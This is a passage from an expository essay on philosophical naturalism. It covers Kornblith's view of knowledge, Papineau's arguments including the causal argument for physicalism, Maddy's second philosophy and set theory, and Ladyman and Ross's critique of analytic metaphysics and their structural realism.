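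Hilary Putnam supported this theory with an example from physics. As Kornblith reports it, Newton said that mass is independent of velocity and Einstein said that it is not. If each used "mass" for whatever fitted his own description, they were talking about different things and didn't disagree. The history of physics makes better sense if we say they had conflicting beliefs about the same thing.

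The example helps Kornblith only if "knowledge" works like "mass" or "gold". One reason to doubt this is that human knowledge may differ in kind from a plover's. Even when we don't reflect, much of what we know depends on logical reasoning that may be impossible without language. Kornblith can answer that such reasoning is another reliable way of reaching the truth. But then ethologists would be studying only what we share with other animals, while epistemologists have mostly been interested in what we don't, such as our ability to give and criticise reasons.

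It is also unclear why ethology should be decisive. Dan Greco, one of the philosophers on Kornblith's own list, draws on game theory and computer science, where something is "common knowledge" if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Greco uses this idea to defend the thesis that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. But a plover can reliably spot foxes without having any beliefs about its own knowledge. Kornblith's strategy therefore seems to give conflicting answers depending on whether we start from ethology or game theory.

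A further objection is that we already need the concept of knowledge to pick out the right kind. Every lump of gold is also a lump of metal, so pointing at lumps doesn't settle whether we are naming gold or metal. Likewise, every case of knowledge is also a case of true belief, and ethologists have a use for both categories. To decide that "knowledge" refers to *reliably produced* true belief, Kornblith has to compare the candidates with what we ordinarily count as knowledge.

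Kornblith can largely accept this. He claims only that the investigator's concept need not contribute very much to the inquiry, and he agrees that inquiry starts from obvious cases. He points out that nobody would ask chemists to spend millennia describing everyday ideas about chemistry before looking at any chemicals. This seems a fair criticism of how much time philosophers have spent on analysis. But the concept matters more when the candidates are hard to tell apart, as they are here.

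If ethologists study knowledge, epistemologists may seem to have nothing left to study. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found it unclear how Kornblith would distinguish philosophy from the other sciences that study how we come to know things. Kornblith answers that philosophers ask their own questions, for instance about how theories relate to evidence. Biologists also have their own subject, even though they depend on chemistry.

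### Papineau's three claims

Papineau notes that philosophy is obviously like science in some ways and unlike it in others, since philosophers don't use particle accelerators. A naturalist therefore has to say which similarities matter. Papineau (2009), in *The Poverty of Analysis*, names three:

1. Philosophical claims are synthetic.
2. Philosophers know them a posteriori, with the same kind of empirical support that scientific theories have.
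3. The central questions of philosophy concern the actual world, and not what is possible or necessary.

His defence of the first claim doesn't depend on Quine's attack on analyticity. Papineau (2015), in *The Nature of A Priori Intuitions*, accepts that some statements are analytic but argues that they are of no interest to philosophers. His examples include phlogiston, which chemists once believed burning things give off. Simplifying slightly, we can separate two statements:

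- There is a substance that burning things give off.
- If there is a substance that burning things give off, it is phlogiston.

Philosophers call the first a Ramsey sentence and the second a Carnap sentence. The Carnap sentence is analytic, and we can accept it without believing in phlogiston. The Ramsey sentence is synthetic and is the one that gives chemists something to investigate. Papineau thinks the same is true in philosophy. People who don't believe in souls know what the word "soul" means, but they don't wonder what souls are made of. So even followers of the Canberra Plan, who begin by analysing everyday concepts, should really be interested in everyday beliefs.

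Papineau applies this to free will. He thinks it is arbitrary whether we use "free" for any action that stems from the agent's beliefs and desires, or only for those that are also undetermined. The serious questions are whether any such actions are undetermined and, if none are, whether this should affect how we praise and blame people. Separating these questions from the choice of words helps. But many people who argue about free will surely care about the question of blame, and it is hard to see how empirical evidence could answer it.

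On the second claim, he accepts that we may inherit some reliable synthetic beliefs, such as that physical objects don't vanish when nobody is looking. But he denies that we can rely on such beliefs in philosophy, because a philosophical problem is a sign that some of our natural assumptions are wrong. Intuitions also have a poor record. Philosophers once found it obvious that space must be Euclidean and that a purely mechanical being could not reason.

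One difficulty for the third claim is that many philosophical claims are necessarily true if they are true at all. For example, if knowledge is reliably produced true belief, it could not have been anything else. Papineau replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that chemistry is no different. If water is H<sub>2</sub>O, it is necessarily H<sub>2</sub>O, but chemists want to know about actual water. Similarly, someone can be interested in John's age, which is 47, without caring that 47 is a prime number. Papineau concedes that mathematics, morality and claims about possibility itself fit his account less easily, and that naturalists might have to make exceptions for them.

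### Why philosophers need few new data

Naturalists think that philosophers seldom need new data because their problems consist of conflicting assumptions. Papineau (1993), in the introduction to *Philosophical Naturalism*, adds that experience often supports these assumptions. For example, we believe that we act freely, but we also have good evidence that human beings are subject to the same laws of nature as everything else. More evidence for either belief would not remove the conflict.

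His favourite example is a puzzle about mirrors. Light reflects in the same way in all directions, so why does a mirror reverse left and right but not up and down? We don't need a new experiment in optics to solve this. On the usual solution, a mirror on a wall reverses only front and back. If you raise your right hand, the hand that goes up in the mirror is directly opposite it. It looks like a left hand because you imagine a person who has turned round to face you, and turning round swaps left and right. The mistake was a hidden assumption about how we compare ourselves with our reflections.

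Papineau thinks thought experiments help us find such assumptions. Galileo's argument about falling bodies is an example. If heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, a heavy body with a light one tied to it should fall faster than the heavy body alone, because the pair weighs more. But the light body should also slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall more slowly. Anyone who believed that heavy bodies fall faster has to give up an assumption.

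A thought experiment can be useful even if it relies on a false assumption. Einstein used one to argue that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and physicists have since rejected one of its assumptions. But his argument led John Bell to derive an inequality that experimenters could test, and their results ruled out theories in which particles carry hidden properties and cannot influence one another at a distance. Papineau's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point about personal identity. If someone's memories moved to a new body, most of us would feel that the person had moved too. This intuition reveals what we assume about persons, but few philosophers now think it settles what a person is.

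Papineau thus explains why imaginary cases are worth discussing without supposing that we have a special faculty for judging them. He goes too far, though, when he says an assumption gains no support from seeming right. When assumptions conflict, we have to decide which to give up. He wants us to assess each one on its merits, but when no observation bears directly on an assumption, it is hard to see how we could ignore its plausibility.

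### The causal argument for physicalism

Physicalism about the mind is the view that mental states are nothing over and above physical states. The main argument for it shows how a philosopher can reach a substantial conclusion from evidence that others have collected. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Mental causes have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a fully physical cause.
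3. The physical effects of mental causes do not always have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. Therefore, mental causes are not separate from physical causes.

Suppose you want a taxi, and your desire makes your arm go up. By premise 2, something physical, presumably in your brain, is also enough to make it go up. If your desire were separate from this physical cause, your arm's movement would have two independent causes, and so would everything else you do because you want to. Premise 3 rules this out, so the desire must either be the physical cause or consist in it.

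Scientists have not always had reason to accept premise 2, the causal closure principle. Newton's physics, unlike Leibniz's, allowed for mental forces, and early Newtonians could even suppose that these forces arise spontaneously.

In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists came to accept that energy is conserved. A mental force could still exist if it obeyed strict laws, but one that arose spontaneously might increase the total energy. Many people in the late nineteenth century therefore assumed that mental processes store energy and release it as movement. By the 1950s, after physiologists' work on nerve cells, few scientists still believed in mental forces. Philosophers such as Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart began to publish arguments for physicalism in the same decade. Papineau takes this timing as evidence that they were responding to science and not to philosophical fashion.

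Quantum mechanics threatens closure less than it may seem to. It may imply that some events have no determining cause, but prior physical circumstances still fix their probabilities. A separate mental cause would have to change those probabilities, which a quantum version of the closure principle rules out.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Epiphenomenalists reject the first, at least for conscious experience. They say that the brain produces experience and that it has no effects of its own. Others reject the third and accept that our actions regularly have two sufficient causes. Papineau objects in his entry that nature offers no other examples of either arrangement. E. J. Lowe and Helen Steward are among the few who hold that the mind makes an independent difference to the physical world, which conflicts with the second premise, closure.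 Russellian monists accept closure. They hold that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that consciousness belongs to this inner nature.

The conclusion also leaves open how mental states relate to physical ones. A human and an android could both think about the square root of two, although their physical states might have little in common. Many physicalists therefore say that physical states *realise* thoughts, and that different physical states can realise the same thought. Critics reply that the thought and the physical state are then two causes after all.

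Premise 2 is well supported, but physiologists have not traced every cause in a working human brain. They generalise from the cases they have studied, as scientists usually do. No experiment has shown that nature avoids duplicate causes, so premise 3 relies instead on a general preference for simple theories. Scientists share this preference, but philosophers apply it here to a question that scientists seldom ask.

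### Is this still armchair work?

Opponents of continuity can accept all of this and point out that physiologists did the experiments, while philosophers only reasoned about the results. Hans-Johann Glock takes a position of this kind, according to Mario De Caro's review of *The Cambridge Companion to Philosophical Methodology*. Glock denies that philosophy is continuous with science or has priority over it, and he thinks philosophers must still analyse concepts when they address questions that also interest scientists.

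Kornblith answers that working in an armchair is not the same as reasoning a priori, since we bring to it everything we have learned from experience. De Caro agrees, but questions Kornblith's further claim that armchair results are only tentative until someone checks them empirically. Most scientific results are tentative too, so Kornblith needs to say how much more tentative philosophical ones are.

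The continuity thesis covers both method and evidence, and the naturalists' case is stronger for evidence. The causal argument depends on what physicists and physiologists discovered, and philosophers would have to reconsider it if new experiments revealed a mental force. It is less clear that the methods are the same. Theoretical physicists also look for hidden assumptions and weigh rival ways of removing a contradiction, but this is nearly all that philosophers do.

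Papineau leaves the status of logic open, but he is inclined to count basic logic, which these arguments use, as a priori knowledge that we inherit through biology and culture. This concedes more than Quine did in 1951, when he treated logic as revisable along with everything else. Papineau can accept this because he thinks that logic yields no interesting philosophical conclusions by itself. The causal argument uses logic to derive physicalism from its premises, but it would give us no reason to accept physicalism without the empirical evidence for closure.

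## Maddy's second philosophy and the methods of mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that all knowledge rests on experience. A mathematician can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers without observing anything, and numbers themselves can't be observed. Papineau allows that naturalists may have to make an exception for mathematics. Quine made none, because he thought that the evidence for physics is also evidence for the mathematics that physicists use. The American philosopher Penelope Maddy at first accepted Quine's argument, but came to reject it when she looked at how scientists and mathematicians work.

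### The indispensability argument

Philosophers credit the argument to Quine and Hilary Putnam, and usually state it like this:

1. We should believe in whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without.
2. Our best scientific theories cannot do without mathematical objects, such as numbers, functions and sets.
3. Therefore, we should believe in mathematical objects.

Newton's law of gravitation illustrates the second premise. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To state this for all bodies, we have to represent masses and distances by numbers that we can multiply and divide. Quine and Nelson Goodman tried in 1947 to rewrite science without mathematical objects, and Hartry Field tried again in 1980. In *Three Forms of Naturalism* (2005), Maddy counts these attempts as failures but grants that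 this is debatable.

The first premise rests on two of Quine's ideas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (1998) explains. One is naturalism, on which no authority ranks above science when we ask what exists. The other is his holism, on which successful predictions support a theory's numbers as well as its forces. (Putnam later rejected key elements of this version, as the entry's author, Mark Colyvan, acknowledges in his notes to it.)

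### Atoms before Perrin

Maddy shares Quine's naturalism but rejects his holism, and her main evidence is the history of atomic theory. By 1860 chemists could use the theory to work out consistent atomic weights, and by 1900 physicists were using it to explain the behaviour of gases. The theory already had the virtues that Quine counted as evidence, such as simplicity and wide scope, but some scientists still doubted that atoms were real. In 1904 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald called the atomic hypothesis "an exceedingly useful aid to instruction and investigation", but he warned against confusing the picture with reality.

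Ostwald changed his mind because of work on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. If the liquid consists of molecules, they strike each particle from all sides, and the blows do not quite cancel out. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far a particle should drift as a result:

average of *x*² = *RTt* / (3π*ηaN*)

Here *x* is the distance the particle drifts along a given direction in time *t*, *T* is the temperature, *η* is the liquid's viscosity, *a* is the particle's radius and *R* is a known constant. *N* is the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance. The French physicist Jean Perrin measured the other quantities and obtained a value for *N* of roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, close to the values he got from quite different phenomena. Maddy recounts in *Naturalism: Friends and Foes* (2001) that by 1908 Ostwald accepted that experiments had proved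 atoms exist.

In 1900 atoms were indispensable to the best available theory, but Maddy thinks scientists were right to wait for more direct evidence. If she is right, the first premise is false.

A holist can answer that Perrin provided only more evidence of the same kind, since he confirmed a further prediction of atomic theory and needed Einstein's calculation to interpret his results. This is a fair point about Perrin, but it doesn't rescue the indispensability argument. Physicists took his measurements as evidence for molecules, and it would be odd to say that the measurements also confirmed the existence of π, which appears in the same formula. Another reply is that numbers could not leave traces in an experiment even if they existed, so the lack of traces doesn't count against them. That seems right, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe in numbers, which the indispensability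 argument was supposed to do.

Maddy's second objection concerns idealizations. Physicists who study fluids treat water as a continuous substance, although they know it consists of molecules. They also describe space-time as continuous in general relativity, but they don't think the theory's success settles whether space-time really is continuous. Einstein said that he used the continuum because he could think of nothing better. Scientists thus choose mathematics largely for its convenience, and do not regard everything in a successful theory as confirmed.

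Defenders of the argument have responded by narrowing it. On the newer "explanatory" version, we should believe in the objects that are indispensable to our best explanations. Alan Baker's well-known example is a group of North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. On one hypothesis, these life cycles evolved because 13 and 17 are prime. A predator with a four-year cycle would meet every brood of a 12-year cicada, but would meet a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years. A fact about prime numbers therefore seems to be part of the explanation.

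This version avoids the problem of idealized fluids, but Maddy's point about atoms still applies to it. Atoms already explained a great deal in 1900, as Maddy (2020) implies in *On the question of realism* when she extends the point to inference to the best explanation.

### The Second Philosopher

Maddy calls her approach "second philosophy", in contrast to Descartes' first philosophy. She describes it through an idealized inquirer, the Second Philosopher, who starts with what she perceives, then generalizes, runs experiments and tests theories, and corrects her earlier beliefs and methods as she goes.

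The Second Philosopher has no general criterion for what counts as science. She judges each proposed method by asking what it is meant to find out and whether it succeeds. When Descartes asks her to doubt everything until she reaches something certain, she doesn't dismiss his project as unscientific. She would be delighted to have such certainty, but she follows his reasoning and finds that he hasn't justified his claims.

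Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, compares this kind of naturalist to a religious fundamentalist who takes whatever scientists say as gospel. Maddy replies that her inquirer, the Second Philosopher, doesn't defer to scientists. When asked why she believes in atoms, the Second Philosopher cites Brownian motion and electron microscopes. This answers the charge for an idealized inquirer, and Maddy admits that the Second Philosopher knows far more than she does. But real people can check very little of the evidence for their scientific beliefs, so they have to defer much of the time.

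Because Maddy does without a criterion for what counts as science, she avoids Quine's trouble over how broadly to use the word "science". But this makes the continuity thesis harder to test. If any method that turns out to work can be added to the inquiry, the thesis no longer determines in advance which methods philosophers may use.

The Second Philosopher finds mathematics throughout her best theories, but she sees that mathematicians justify their results by proof, not observation. Quine would hold them to the standards of natural science anyway. Maddy thinks this is a mistake, because mathematicians used their own methods to produce the mathematics that scientists rely on. Her disagreement with Quine has practical consequences for set theory.

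### Is every set constructible?

A set is a collection of things, which are its members. Set theorists picture all sets as built in stages. They start with nothing, and at each stage they form every possible set whose members are already available. The first stage gives only the empty set, and the next four have 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 sets. An infinite stage follows all the finite ones, and the process continues without end. Set theorists call the whole universe of sets V.

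In 1938 Kurt Gödel described a leaner universe, L, whose members are the "constructible" sets. At each stage we add only those sets that we can define by a formula, using what is already available. This makes no difference at the finite stages, since we can define any finite set by listing its members, but it matters once there are infinitely many things to choose from. "The even numbers" defines a set, but a random selection of whole numbers may have no definition. There are more sets of whole numbers than there are formulas, so the first infinite stage leaves most of them out. Some appear later, when there is more to use in definitions. The axiom V = L is the claim that every set appears at some stage.

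The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) do not settle whether V = L is true. Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, adding V = L cannot produce a contradiction. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed the same for its negation. Mathematicians therefore need some reason other than a proof to accept or reject the axiom. In *Believing the Axioms*, Maddy (1988) called the question of how to justify such unproven claims especially pressing in set theory.

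One attraction of V = L is that it implies the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. ZFC also leaves this conjecture open. Quine favoured V = L for its economy. He saw no hope of applying the higher reaches of set theory in science, so he thought only general virtues such as simplicity could guide us there.

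Set theorists almost unanimously disagree with him, and Maddy thinks that they have good reasons. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One aim of set theory is to provide a single foundation in which mathematicians can model every mathematical structure.
2. Set theorists should therefore make the universe of sets as generous as they can. Maddy calls this maxim MAXIMIZE.
3. V = L excludes structures that they could otherwise have. In 1961, for example, Dana Scott proved that it rules out "measurable cardinals", a type of extremely large infinity.
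4. Rejecting V = L costs little, because L is still there as a part of V, and anyone interested in constructible sets can study them there.

Maddy judges the axiom by how well it serves the aims of set theory, so nothing in this argument depends on physics. Quine could object that scientists prefer theories with fewer entities. But Maddy agrees with John Burgess, another naturalist, that physicists adopt whatever mathematics is useful without worrying about how many abstract objects it involves.

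The third step is open to dispute. Joel David Hamkins argues in *A multiverse perspective on the axiom of constructibility* that the case against V = L assumes a fixed supply of ordinals, the numbers that count the stages. If we can instead always extend a universe by adding further stages, then a universe that contains non-constructible sets can generally be part of a larger one in which V = L holds, so the axiom looks much less restrictive. Whether the supply of ordinals is fixed seems to be at least partly a philosophical question, which is awkward for Maddy because she wants the case against V = L to be purely mathematical.

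MAXIMIZE also bears on current research. Schatz argued in 2024 that the maxim favours the axiom Martin's Maximum over the axiom V = Ultimate L, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008, revised June 2025 by Alexander Paseau and Marianna Antonutti Marfori). The choice matters because the continuum hypothesis is false on the first axiom and true on the second.

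### Two sets of standards

Maddy thus gives mathematicians authority over mathematics. But she doesn't let them decide philosophical questions about it, such as whether sets really exist. The Second Philosopher treats those as questions about a human activity and its place in the world, and answers them by the standards of natural science. Paseau and Antonutti Marfori compare this view, as she set it out in 1997, with those of Quine and Burgess:

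| | Standards for mathematics | Standards for the philosophy of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | Natural science | Natural science |
| Burgess | Mathematics and natural science | Mathematics and natural science |
| Maddy | Mathematics | Natural science |

Her division assumes that mathematics is autonomous, meaning that arguments from outside it do not justify mathematical claims. She supports this with the history of the axiom of choice. The axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set containing exactly one member of each, even if nobody can give a rule for choosing them. Early in the twentieth century the French mathematicians Baire, Borel and Lebesgue objected that a mathematical object exists only if we can define it. Their colleagues adopted the axiom anyway because it was so useful in algebra and elsewhere.

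Paseau and Antonutti Marfori doubt that philosophy played so small a part. Several set theorists have said they accept the axiom of choice partly because they believe in a universe of sets that exists independently of our definitions. Maddy can call this belief an inspiration rather than a justification, but she then has to explain how to tell the two apart.

The autonomy of mathematics doesn't refute the continuity of philosophy with science, since philosophers of mathematics still use the methods of science. But it conflicts with Quine's broader view that all knowledge is judged by the same kind of evidence.

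### Could an astrologer say the same?

Astrologers have their own methods too. If outsiders may not criticize mathematics, an astrologer or a theologian could claim the same protection.

Maddy replies by distinguishing two kinds of astrology. Applied astrology makes claims about the ordinary world, such as that the positions of the planets affect people's lives. The Second Philosopher can test these claims by her usual methods, and finds them false. Pure astrology would concern only supernatural vibrations that have no effect on anything physical. Science cannot refute it, but scientists have no use for it, so the Second Philosopher needs to study it only as a psychologist or sociologist would. Mathematics is different because scientists constantly use it, so she has to understand how its methods contribute to their success. Maddy gives the same answer about theology.

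Much of higher set theory has no known application, so this reply might seem to protect only part of mathematics. Maddy answers that pure and applied mathematics are closely connected, and that branches once thought useless have become central to science. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it in general relativity. Such cases are a good reason not to discard pure mathematics, but they don't show that any particular axiom about huge infinities is true.

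In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paseau and Antonutti Marfori raise a deeper objection. If mathematics deserves our trust because scientists use it, it seems that scientific standards should decide which mathematical claims we accept, as Quine thought. In *Maddy and Mathematics*, Roland (2007) adds that naturalism is attractive because it explains why scientific methods are reliable. Roland argues that Maddy cannot similarly explain why mathematical methods are reliable without giving up their autonomy.

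Her later work suggests a solution. In 2011 she argued that we need not regard set theory as true, and in 2022 she developed this into "enhanced if-thenism". On this view, set theorists work out what follows from various axioms, and they choose axioms that lead to interesting and fruitful mathematics. (She treats simple arithmetic differently, and thinks that claims like 2 + 2 = 4 correspond to basic logical truths about the world.) We can then respect the rejection of V = L without believing that non-constructible sets exist. An astrologer could also work out what follows from astrological assumptions, but this would give us no reason to believe them.

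This removes most of the inconsistency, but it makes the autonomy of mathematics less significant. On this reading, mathematicians decide which axioms to study, and what we should believe depends on scientific standards. Paseau and Antonutti Marfori call a similar reading of Maddy's 1997 book scientific naturalism in all but name.

An exceptionalist may still ask why philosophers can't keep methods of their own if mathematicians can. By Maddy's reasoning, philosophers would first have to show that their methods contribute to the rest of inquiry. Formal logic is a strong candidate for such a contribution, since philosophers developed much of it and computer scientists now depend on it. But logicians establish their results by proof, as mathematicians do, so their success is no reason to trust intuitions about cases like Gettier's.

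## Metaphysics guided by physics and the case against the armchair

Maddy lets mathematicians keep their own methods because scientists depend on their results, but metaphysicians can't easily claim that scientists depend on theirs. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that much of what metaphysicians write contributes nothing to human knowledge. Their target is analytic metaphysics, which studies objects, properties, time and causation largely by argument and imagined cases. They would keep metaphysics only to fit the results of the sciences together. Tsou cites the book as an example of empirically driven philosophy, and meeting its demands would come close to replacing most current metaphysics.

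### Little things and microbangings

Ladyman and Ross complain that metaphysicians rely on a picture of matter that physicists have abandoned. In this picture, the world is a container full of objects that affect one another mainly by collision. Each object is also a container, and the smaller objects inside it explain what it does. Ladyman and Ross mock this as a world of "little things" and "microbangings". They object that metaphysicians still ask which collections of particles make up a further object, or whether everything consists of parts that have no parts of their own.

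In *Protecting rainforest realism*, a symposium on the book, Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010) largely accept this complaint. Humphreys cites David Lewis's "Humean supervenience", roughly the thesis that the local qualities at each point and the distances between points settle everything else about the world. Quantum physics allows "entangled" systems, whose joint state does not follow from the states of their parts, so Humphreys concludes that the thesis is false. Lewis had written that he would not grieve if physics refuted it, since he mainly wanted to show that it was philosophically defensible. But Katherine Hawley, another contributor, points out that metaphysicians dispute Humean supervenience, so its failure doesn't discredit the whole field.

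Ladyman and Ross also argue against relying on intuitions. Our ancestors had to judge distances and the movements of animals, but they gained nothing from being right about the very small or the very distant. Natural selection therefore gives us no reason to trust what seems obvious about such things.

This is convincing for particles, but many metaphysical arguments concern statues and tables. Cian Dorr, in his review of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, adds that "intuitively" is often just a polite way to introduce a premise without arguing for it. Melnyk (2011), in *Can Metaphysics Be Naturalized?*, finds the critique of mainstream metaphysics powerful but the evidence against intuitions too general. He would first find out whether metaphysical intuitions vary with culture or education, and where they come from.

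### The principle of naturalistic closure

Ladyman and Ross propose the *principle of naturalistic closure* to separate useful metaphysics from the rest. According to this principle, we should take a new metaphysical claim seriously only if it would help show how two or more scientific hypotheses explain more together than separately. At least one of the hypotheses must come from fundamental physics, which they define as the part of physics about which measurements taken anywhere in the universe give information.

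A theory can "explain more" without explaining more facts. Melnyk traces this idea to Philip Kitcher's account of unification, on which we understand the world better when we can explain the same things with fewer basic patterns of argument.

A claim about the direction of time could plausibly pass. The basic laws of motion hardly distinguish past from future. They allow an ice cube to melt in warm water, but also lukewarm water to separate into warm water and ice. Under the second law of thermodynamics, only the first happens, but the law doesn't explain why. Suppose we claim that time has no built-in direction, and that the difference between past and future comes from the extremely orderly state in which the universe began. Since disorderly arrangements vastly outnumber orderly ones, almost any system that starts out orderly will become less so. We can then derive thermodynamic behavior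 from the laws of motion and the starting state, so we need one fewer pattern of explanation.

Dorr gives the example of a sculptor who made a statue this morning out of clay that is several years old. One could argue that, since the statue and the clay differ in age, they must be distinct, and so two material objects can be in the same place at once. This argument uses no scientific hypothesis, so by the principle we should not take its conclusion seriously.

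Dorr objects that the principle doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. Someone who believes both premises and sees what follows from them can hardly ignore the conclusion. Ladyman and Ross might dismiss the question, as they dismiss the puzzle of whether a table is still the same table after losing a few particles. That may be the right response, but they would need to show what is wrong with the question, and the principle doesn't help them do that. Dorr adds that the principle seems to exclude the argument from relativity against the view that only the present exists, because that argument relies on a single scientific theory.

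Another difficulty is that Ladyman and Ross don't define "metaphysical claim". *The Principle of Naturalistic Closure and Naughty Metaphysics* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, asks whether the claim that space-time contains paths leading back into their own past is metaphysical, scientific or both. The same question arises for my example about time, since a claim about the early universe looks like ordinary cosmology.

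The principle also doesn't seem to pass its own test, since it doesn't unify any scientific hypotheses. Ladyman and Ross reply in the symposium that the outlook behind it is a stance, which they recommend as sensible without claiming to have shown that it is true. This avoids the contradiction, but a metaphysician who doesn't share their aims can decline the recommendation.

### Must other sciences give way to physics?

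Ladyman and Ross require a link to fundamental physics partly because they think it has priority over the other sciences. If a hypothesis in biology or geology conflicts with what fundamental physicists agree on, they say we should reject it for that reason alone. As evidence for this priority, they cite the many failed attempts to find non-physical causes of physical events.

Melnyk answers that this record doesn't justify so strong a rule. When biology and physics conflict, physicists may have misunderstood some of the physical causes. The nineteenth-century dispute over the age of the Earth is a good example. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, a period that seemed too short for Darwin's theory and for many geologists. His physics was incomplete because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. Conflict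 with physics is therefore strong evidence against a hypothesis, but other evidence can outweigh it.

### Two electrons with the same properties

Ladyman and Ross's own metaphysics starts from the behaviour of quantum particles. Suppose two particles of the same kind can each be in state 1 or state 2, and all arrangements are equally likely. If the particles behaved like coins, there would be four arrangements, because "A in 1 and B in 2" would differ from "B in 1 and A in 2". To predict what happens, physicists have to count those two arrangements as one. Fermions, such as electrons, also never share a state, whereas bosons, such as photons, can.

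| | Both in state 1 | Both in state 2 | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It seems that swapping two electrons doesn't produce a new situation, and so that there is no fact about which is which.

The two electrons in a helium atom make the puzzle sharper. In the atom's lowest energy state they have the same mass, the same charge and the same distribution around the nucleus. Their joint spin state is

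(↑↓ − ↓↑) / √2,

where the first arrow in each pair stands for one electron and the second for the other. If we measure either electron's spin along any direction, we have an even chance of finding "up". Everything we can say about one electron by itself is therefore true of the other. According to a principle associated with Leibniz, the identity of indiscernibles, things that share all their properties are a single thing. Yet helium has two electrons.

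Philosophers have responded in several ways. Some give each electron a basic identity that doesn't depend on its properties. Others deny that electrons are individuals, and compare them to pounds in a bank account. An account can contain two pounds although there is no fact about which pound is which. Simon Saunders pointed out that the electrons also stand in a relation. Each has a spin opposite to the other's, and nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two of them. (It is disputed whether bosons always stand in a relation of this kind.)

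Ladyman and Ross draw on Saunders's idea and conclude that individuals are "nothing over and above the nexus of relations in which they stand". They also note that quantum mechanics is compatible with treating particles either as individuals or as non-individuals. They commit themselves only to the structure of relations that the theory describes, which both accounts share. This commitment is the core of *ontic structural realism*, the view that structure is more fundamental than objects.

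An obvious objection is that a relation needs things to relate. Saying that two electrons have opposite spins seems to assume that there are already two electrons. Ladyman and Ross answer that whatever stands in a relation turns out, on further analysis, to be a relational structure itself. The helium example gives us good reason to doubt that an electron has an identity of its own, but it doesn't show that there could be relations without anything that stands in them.

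Humphreys suggests that the case against individuals extends to ordinary gases. Mixing two samples of the same gas at the same temperature and pressure does not raise the entropy (roughly, the disorder), and he thinks it would if the molecules were distinguishable. But mixing two glasses of the same milk doesn't raise the entropy either, even though the fat droplets differ from one another. So the lack of an increase can't by itself show that molecules aren't individuals.

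### Does structure survive when theories change?

Ladyman and Ross's second argument for structural realism comes from the history of science. Many philosophers think it would be a miracle if theories that correctly predict new phenomena were completely wrong about the world. But some successful theories referred to things that don't exist, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light. Ladyman and Ross respond that such theories were right about structure, by which they mean relations of necessity, possibility and probability among phenomena. Einstein, for example, kept the classical equation for gravity as a limiting case of his own.

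Stanford offers a counterexample from biology. J. F. Meckel correctly predicted that gill slits would appear in the human embryo, because he believed that embryos pass through the adult forms of their ancestors. Biologists now reject this relation between development and evolution altogether, so the structure behind a successful prediction was not retained. Ladyman and Ross reply that a generalization about particular historical processes is not the kind of structure they mean. That removes the counterexample but makes their thesis harder to test, because they need a way to tell in advance which parts of a theory count as structure.

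The claim that "structure comes before objects" is also unclear, and Dorr distinguishes several readings of it. The mildest is that we could describe the world completely without naming particular objects, although we would still say that there are objects of various kinds. A stronger reading is that we needn't mention objects at all. A more radical one is that the world consists of mathematical structures, some of which are also physically realized. We can't tell from physics which of these is right.

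This is an example of a problem that Ladyman and Ross acknowledge, which is that science usually, and perhaps always, leaves metaphysical questions open. Melnyk worries that we may get only as much metaphysics out of science as we put in. If so, committing ourselves to whatever the rival accounts share won't solve the problem, because philosophers can also disagree about how to describe what the accounts share.

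### Metaphysics as model building

L. A. Paul gave a rather different account of metaphysics in 2012. She agrees that metaphysicians should use methods similar to those of scientists, but thinks they already do, and that they differ from scientists in their subject matter. Brading (2016), in *Metaphysics as modelling*, sets out and criticizes her position. Physicists and chemists can explain how an object's parts hold together, but on Paul's view metaphysicians must determine whether those parts form a genuine whole. They build models of how parts might form a whole and compare them for virtues such as simplicity, much as scientists compare their own models. They also treat ordinary experience as a fallible but broadly reliable guide. Paul thinks scientists usually take notions like causation and persistence for granted, while metaphysicians examine them.

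Brading agrees that there are distinctively metaphysical questions, but denies that scientists leave the concepts involved unexamined. Scientists have often revised a concept while developing a theory, even if the finished theory may seem to take it for granted. Physicists, for example, repeatedly changed the concepts of space and time as they tried to explain how bodies move. Anyone who studies only the everyday concepts may miss the physicists' reasons for changing them.

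The comparison to scientific models also faces the same difficulty as Quine's arguments from economy, since it is hard to name an observation that would favour one view over its rival. Someone who thinks chairs exist and someone who thinks there are only particles arranged in the shape of chairs will expect the same observations. That leaves only simplicity to decide between them, and Paul needs a reason to think it can.

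In *A Formal Apology for Metaphysics*, Baron (2018) avoids this problem by comparing metaphysics to pure mathematics, which is valuable even where it is detached from science. But Melnyk had already pointed out that mathematicians agree on a vast and growing number of results, whereas metaphysicians go on disagreeing, which suggests that metaphysicians lack a reliable method for finding the truth. Even if Baron's comparison shows that metaphysics is worth doing, it doesn't establish that metaphysicians discover what the world is like.

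### Middle positions and standards of progress

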